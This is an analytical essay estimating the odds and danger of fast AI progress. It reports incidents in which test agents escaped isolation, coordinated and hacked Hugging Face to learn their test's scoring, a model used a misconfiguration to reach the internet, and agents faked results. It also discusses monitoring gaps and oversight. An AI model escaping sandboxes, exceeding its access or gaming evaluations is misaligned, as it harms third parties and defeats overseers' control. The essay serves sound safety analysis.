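Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI already speeds up research enough to keep the acceleration going. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimate that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They also estimate that efficiency and research effort have recently grown at the same rate, which corresponds to an *r* of 1. At that value, the acceleration sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research productivity, an increase of about 15% per point.

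They roughly estimate that the actual effect has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as productive, less than the factor of two required. They add that the effect has been growing. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says its researchers can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

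The calculation's figure for growth in research effort may already be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than the calculation assumes, but efficiency is not, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to produce very fast progress, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that less than doubling its strength would be enough. Naam also reads recent models' results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. The two estimates differ so much that neither should carry much weight alone.

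A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 60% of the required strength, every 1% gain from more people or chips produces a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%, so in the long run progress would be 2.5 times as fast as without the loop. At 90%, it would be ten times as fast, which could count as compressed progress even though it would fade if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. On Naam's figures, the loop is at 10–20% of the required strength and makes progress at most 25% faster.

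Anthropic's R&D Automation Index shows how quickly AI's role in research could change. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index grades research work from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works without human involvement). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at AL5.

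Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and no outsider can yet repeat the measurement. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company concedes there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-produced work is risky.

Even an accurate index would not measure the pace of progress. If AI did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about a third faster. At 90%, it would go ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. Most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few tasks, so a steady rise in the index could lead to a rather abrupt change in pace. Those tasks may also be the hardest to automate, in which case the index could stall just before the largest speedups.

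The measured gains from AI are larger for code output than for overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues collect figures showing that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's own report on a spring 2026 model put the productivity gain at about four times, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. All of these gains are self-reported. METR estimated in November that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, mostly because of AI, which would mean progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. If that figure already reflects the full effect of AI's help, the feedback loop is at about 40% of the strength needed for the fast branch.

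Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. The measurements support this, showing that the self-improvement loop has become noticeably stronger within a year but is still not self-sustaining.

### How often technologies jump

A jump can happen without a feedback loop, so none of these models covers it. AI Impacts' 2020 study *Discontinuous progress in history* looked for jumps in 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress, at the earlier rate, all at once. These included the first nuclear weapons, which raised the power of explosives, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which raised the speed of messages.

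Ten is a surprisingly large number, but the group searched for trends with breaks, so the sample exaggerates how common breaks are. Some of the ten also weren't jumps in the relevant sense, because inputs rose too. The *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship, was far larger than any earlier ship mainly because its builders used far more material and money. An AI company that suddenly spent a hundred times as much on a training run might get a similar break in the trend, and other people could predict it from the chip orders.

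The record within AI is harder to interpret than it looks. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations to find where better algorithms came from. Most of the improvement they could explain between 2012 and 2023 came from one change, replacing an older design called the LSTM with the transformer, which today's language models use. Many of the other innovations contributed little.

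Although this progress depended heavily on one idea, it came gradually because the transformer's advantage is small in small models and grows with computing power. Companies took years to build enough chips to benefit from it fully. The smooth record, which is part of Shah and colleagues' case for continuity, is therefore partly a result of the slow growth of computing power. If somebody found an equally good design now, the chips to exploit it would already exist, and the benefit could arrive within a few training runs. That makes a jump more plausible than the smooth curve suggests, though such a jump would still fall well short of Steven Byrnes's scenario, in which a handful of chips is enough.

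### One test can leap while general ability does not

Recent test results seem to support both sides. The best model's score on Epoch AI's capability index was 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the trend since September 2024 is 14 points a year. The index rose faster after April 2024 than before, but nothing since then resembles a jump. An advance worth two years of recent progress would raise the index by about 30 points from one leading model to the next, which is more than it rose between December 2024 and September 2026.

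Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, show a very different pattern. According to ARC Prize, which runs the test, the best score at its release in March 2026 was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September. Judged by this test alone, AI would seem to have gone from helpless to competent in half a year.

Part of the explanation is the percentage scale. A percentage score barely moves while a system fails nearly every task, rises quickly when its ability reaches the difficulty of most of the tasks, and flattens near 100%. The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, don't follow this curve. On ARC-AGI-3 they rose about 86-fold in the four months to July and about fourfold in the next six weeks, which is close to a threefold rise every month throughout. This is weak evidence of a steady trend, because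 there are only three points and the models come from different companies. But it does show that a score can rise sharply without a break in the underlying trend.

Ord gives an extreme case of the same effect. One person could measure an AI system by the average time between its mistakes, and another by the percentage of answers it gets right. If the system stops making mistakes, the first measure goes to infinity and the second rises only to 100%, though the system could still be unable to do anything outside the test used to measure it.

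Tests also cover only a few skills, and scores can depend on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with ARC Prize's standard set-up and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing long sequences of work. A broad index averages across skills, so a leap in one moves it only slightly unless the others improve too.

A single part of AI research could also leap in this way. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one algorithm and then can't improve it much further. If two processes each use half of the compute, making one of them a thousand times more efficient only roughly halves the total. Early in such a spurt, the company's figures might look like the start of an explosion.

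The steadiness of the broad index is therefore better evidence about jumps than any single test, but the index covers only about three and a half years, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. Even if there were a 20% chance of a jump every year, a period that long would pass without one almost half the time. The index can't justify a very low *f* without evidence from the longer history of technology.

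### What range of *f* this leaves

This evidence makes some values of *f* much easier to defend than others, but nobody can calculate *f* from it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that existing evidence is insufficient for forecasting automated AI research, and that extreme explosions in AI progress may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

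A forecaster needs three probabilities to estimate how likely the fast branch is by 2050. The first is the chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by then. The expert panel's answers imply about 40% for AGI, and the automation of AI research could well come earlier, so 40% to 90% is reasonable. The second is the chance that automation would compress years of progress into months. This could be about 10% if experiments need ever more chips or the last human tasks are hard to automate, and about 60% if *r* is near the estimate for language models or the switch to automated research itself greatly speeds up progress. The third is the chance of a jump before full automation. A sceptic might say 1%, while Ryan Greenblatt estimates 10% for an advance worth two years of progress.

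The low values give 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.01, or 5%. The high values give 1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.6) × (1 − 0.1), or just under 60%. These limits are matters of judgement, and the two chances combined in each might not be independent. The whole range would be lower for a 2030 deadline, because full automation might not have happened by then.

An *f* of 1% by 2050 would require more confidence than any of this evidence supports. A forecaster could arrive at 1% by assigning a 40% chance to automation, a 2% chance to compressed progress after it, and a 0.2% chance to earlier jumps. That would mean being almost certain that some bottleneck will prevent fast progress, but METR's researchers don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming. An *f* above 90% would require similar confidence that no bottleneck will prevent it, although measured research gains are still smaller than a self-sustaining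 loop requires.

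## Evidence on how dangerous the fast branch would be

Even with an estimate of *f*, we still need to estimate *R*, which depends heavily on whether safety work speeds up along with everything else. In the earlier example, each round of testing and repair halves the chance that a dangerous flaw survives. Developers working at ten times today's pace had time for only one round, which left a 20% chance. If AI also makes testing and repair twice as fast, they can fit in two rounds, and the risk falls to 10%. If it makes them five times as fast, the risk is 1.25%, and at ten times it is 0.04%. The risk varies by a factor of 500, although AI progress is equally fast in every case.

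Until 2026, people could only guess how much safety work would speed up. That year, researchers began to measure how well AI agents do safety work, and a serious incident at OpenAI showed how quickly a leading company notices a problem.

### Automated research on known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of AI agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models. The study came mostly from Anthropic and its fellowship programme.

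| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States something it has internally marked as false |
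| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Meets the measured target instead of the user's actual aim |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open model, using one chip for about half an hour. It then posted the method's score on several public tests for the other agents to build on. The score measured how far the method had closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics,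 general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the improvements were partial. In the sycophancy runs for which Chen and colleagues give figures, the full team of agents closed 23% to 29% of the gap.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

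Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents could learn from each result and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and money, might have done better. A fairer conclusion is that once somebody has decided what to measure, agents can search through possible fixes far more cheaply than people can.

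Another test bears directly on the hope that each generation of AI can help align the next. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten failures in an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours of this work, the early version scored 65% in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

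The two models were only two points apart on Epoch's capability index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. At ten times that rate, AI would gain two points in about five days, and a 60-hour repair would still fit within that time. A jump worth two years of progress would create a gap of about 30 points, and the experiment provides no evidence about a gap of that size.

### Failures nobody has a test for

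All ten failures had public tests before the agents started. Chen and colleagues also used an unseen test, but it measured the same failure in a different way. It therefore shows that a fix for deception reduces deception elsewhere, not that the agents could find or fix a failure nobody had described. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that without a test, the agents have nothing to measure improvement against.

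OpenAI met this problem with a model it had trained to work on tasks for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use inside the company revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests based on those failures. Automated researchers could presumably speed up the work that came after the failures appeared, but they could do less to speed up the first step, which was letting people use the model for real work until something went wrong.

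Chen and colleagues expect this difference to grow. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial took half an hour. If a failure appears only after an AI has worked for several days, each trial takes several days. They therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than ability, which is easier to get feedback on.

A worse possibility is that automated safety research seems to succeed when it hasn't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even AI agents that don't sabotage the research could produce convincing results that share the same errors, because many important questions in alignment have no clear test and people are poor at judging the answers. Developers would then train the next system in the false belief that they had made it safe.

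Good safety methods also have to be built into the product. Shah told Wiblin that his team at Google DeepMind mostly knows what it would like to do, and that the harder part is fitting a safety change into a model that must meet perhaps a hundred other requirements. A change that helps with one requirement can unexpectedly harm several others, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. It can adjust filters outside the model more quickly, but filters don't solve every problem. Many more ideas from automated researchers would not remove this constraint unless AI also took over the engineering.

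### Research without a score

AI already seems to be good at the engineering. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had just submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question, close to alignment research, was how far developers can control the characters that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when data has changed too much for a model to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running AI models and additional money for chips. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would any conference submission.

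The agents did all of the engineering, including reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computer set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. Nearly all of the project members who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck. But the papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents failed mainly in judgement. They began with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original researchers, but abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach, and both finished with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

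Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, another member of the team, are prominent sceptics about fast progress. However, the project published the reviews for others to check, and repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

The main agents in this study ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that Chen and colleagues used, so the very different results probably have more to do with the tasks than with the model. The agents improved quickly when a computer could score each attempt, but not when they had to judge their answers themselves.

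This doesn't carry over directly to *R*, because automated research can hardly set off the fast branch unless AI is good at whatever AI research requires. If better algorithms depend on the kind of judgement these agents lacked, any AI that starts an explosion will have that judgement, and developers can also use that AI for safety research. Shah's expectation that safety research will keep pace would then look reasonable.

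Fast progress is dangerous if AI can make its successors more capable just by raising scores, while making them safe still takes judgement. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the leading companies' work consists of raising scores. Suppose nearly all of it does, but only half of safety research does. If AI did that half instantly and the other half took as long as before, safety research would go twice as fast while ability grew ten times as fast, which is the case with two rounds of repair and a 10% risk.

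### What the Hugging Face incident shows about early warning

Safety research also depends on noticing when something is wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had given the agents very hard cybersecurity problems and cut them off from the internet and from one another. They contacted one another anyway, got onto the internet and began to work together. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's request and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), about 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

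According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first unauthorised message appeared on 12 May, and one team noticed this kind of activity in late May. On 5 July, after an outage, the company's security staff opened an investigation and closed some of the weaknesses, but the people in charge didn't know about the messages and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were in contact again, and the break-in took place from 11 to 13 July.

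Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. An alert about unusual activity on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on 20 July it realised they were responsible. That was nine days after the break-in began and almost ten weeks after the first message.

OpenAI already had tools that might have caught the agents sooner. It was using AI to monitor the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved at least some of these monitors with hindsight, and an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour would be harder to detect. OpenAI also found that the agents were over a hundred times less likely to compromise computer systems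 when it ran them with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. So the problem arose partly because OpenAI tested its most capable models with fewer safeguards than it uses for its customers.

The company has since made monitoring compulsory whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that for the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. This is a considerable expense, but a rich company can afford it, and it cuts the response time from weeks to about an hour. Such monitoring could keep up with progress at ten times today's pace as long as the monitors can understand what they see. But OpenAI reports that its newest model's reasoning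 is harder to monitor, and Chan and colleagues write that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee in general.

There have been other such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May.

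None of these systems tried to take over anything larger than a computer network, and the Hugging Face agents were still trying to pass a test. Some of them refused to join in, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Some months earlier, Shah had told Wiblin that most known cases of AI systems lying or scheming don't resemble what he really fears, a competent AI with an ambitious aim of its own. The Hugging Face agents were competent, persistent and cooperative, but they didn't show that kind of ambition. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

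### How long the responses took

Besides adding new monitors, OpenAI said in August that it had stopped one stage of training for its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had its own AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October. This is a practical example of AI speeding up safety work.

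The repairs may be incomplete. In October, METR and Redwood reported weaknesses found in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier trial review. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its working safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that neither group had checked the fixes (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

In late September, OpenAI also shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. That protected customers, but halting a release does little to reduce the danger described in *AI 2027*, where people lose control of a system that its developer uses only internally.

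Anthropic also reported incidents in July, according to KTVU, saying after a review of 141,000 test runs that Claude had hacked three organisations. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model from November until at least January. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that he said no incident had prompted the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if security hadn't improved enough by January.

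These delays were voluntary, and companies can change their minds. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Nine months later it still chose to delay a model, but without the pledge, outsiders have less reason to expect such delays.

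Governments have added little that would bind a company in an emergency. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, which no court can enforce. The European Commission, however, has been able since August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose AI models for breaking the EU's AI Act, and to order them to withdraw a model from the market. It had proposed that law more than five years earlier, in April 2021. Chan and colleagues point out that existing reporting rules don't adequately cover the AI systems that companies use for their own research, which matter most in the fast branch. Amodei wants a federal law that would require a risk assessment before each new training run and before internal use, but Congress would have to pass it first.

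The table shows how much AI progress would take place during each of these periods at ten times today's pace.

| Response | Calendar time | Progress in that time at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| From a serious alert to a pause, under OpenAI's new rule | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| From the start of the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI's discovery of its role | 9 days | 3 months |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | Over 3 months |
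| OpenAI's August pause | 2 weeks | Over 4 months |
| Anthropic's delay | At least 6 weeks | At least 14 months |
| From the first unauthorised message to OpenAI's discovery of its role | 10 weeks | Almost 2 years |
| From the proposal of the EU's AI Act to its enforcement against general-purpose models | Over 5 years | Over 50 years |

For a delay in noticing, the last column shows how much more capable AI could become before anyone reacted. A ten-week delay would be as serious as the outdated audit described earlier. For a pause, the column shows how far a company could fall behind a rival that kept going. OpenAI said its eleven-day pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage. At ten times the pace, a pause of the same length would set it back by more than three months of progress at today's rate. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he fears that authoritarian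 states would then build powerful AI first.

Pauses would also take up far more of the time. OpenAI's two pauses added up to 25 days. Suppose each year's worth of progress causes problems that require that many days of pauses. At today's pace, the company would be paused about 6% of the time. At ten times the pace, a year's worth of progress would take about 37 days, so another 25 days of pauses would take up 40% of the time and reduce the overall pace to about six times today's. A company that stopped for every problem would therefore reduce *f* as well as *R*, but it would have to make a much larger sacrifice than any company made in 2026.

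Anthropic has introduced one rule that applies without an alarm to trigger it. After training a model that advances the state of the art, the company will wait 14 days before using it to help improve later ones. This sets a minimum time between generations, which Toby Ord showed would prevent a runaway explosion. But if training took no time, the rule would allow 26 generations a year, and if each brought three months of progress at today's pace, AI would advance six and a half times as fast as it does now. The rule is also experimental and applies only to Anthropic.

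### What this implies for *R*

The events of 2026 support a fairly hopeful reading. AI systems misbehaved while they were still too weak to do irreparable harm, the kind of small early failure that people with low estimates expect. The companies published what happened, let outsiders investigate, and spent time and money repairing their safeguards. Anthropic later delayed a model even though no incident had forced it to. If companies keep responding like this, and automated monitoring and research speed up along with everything else, *R* could be low for compressed progress.

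The same events also support a much less hopeful reading. OpenAI took almost ten weeks to understand what its agents were doing, and found out only after another company had reported an attack. One of its teams had seen part of the problem in May, but the warning didn't reach the people who needed it. Another model reached the internet in September, despite the improvements made over the summer. Progress was only moderately fast during this time, at about twice the earlier rate by METR's estimate for Anthropic. If companies can barely keep up now, they would probably fall far behind at ten times today's pace, and *R* could be tens of per cent.

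The first reading is more convincing for technical safeguards, which can act within minutes and can be improved with AI's help, and the second for organisations, where people have to recognise a problem, tell one another and agree to stop. Legislation is even slower, as Shah expects.

A rough calculation gives very different values of *R* on the two readings. Suppose that under compressed progress there is a 40% chance that some system develops a flaw that could cause an existential catastrophe. On the hopeful reading, people fail to stop it in time in one case out of ten, so the risk is 4%. On the other reading, they fail in seven cases out of ten, so the risk is 28%. Jumps carry a higher risk because almost none of this evidence applies to them, so Shah's 70% is a reasonable figure to use. If jumps make up 5% of the fast branch on the hopeful reading and 20% on the other, *R* is about 7%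 on the first and 36% on the second. These inputs are judgements, and the events of 2026 show only that neither reading is far-fetched.

Someone who thinks alignment is easy could lower the 40% to 5%. On the hopeful reading, compressed progress would then add only about half a percentage point to *R*, but the jumps would still add 3.5 points, for a total of about 4%. To get *R* below 1%, they would also have to believe that almost none of the fast branch consists of jumps, or that people would survive nearly all of them.
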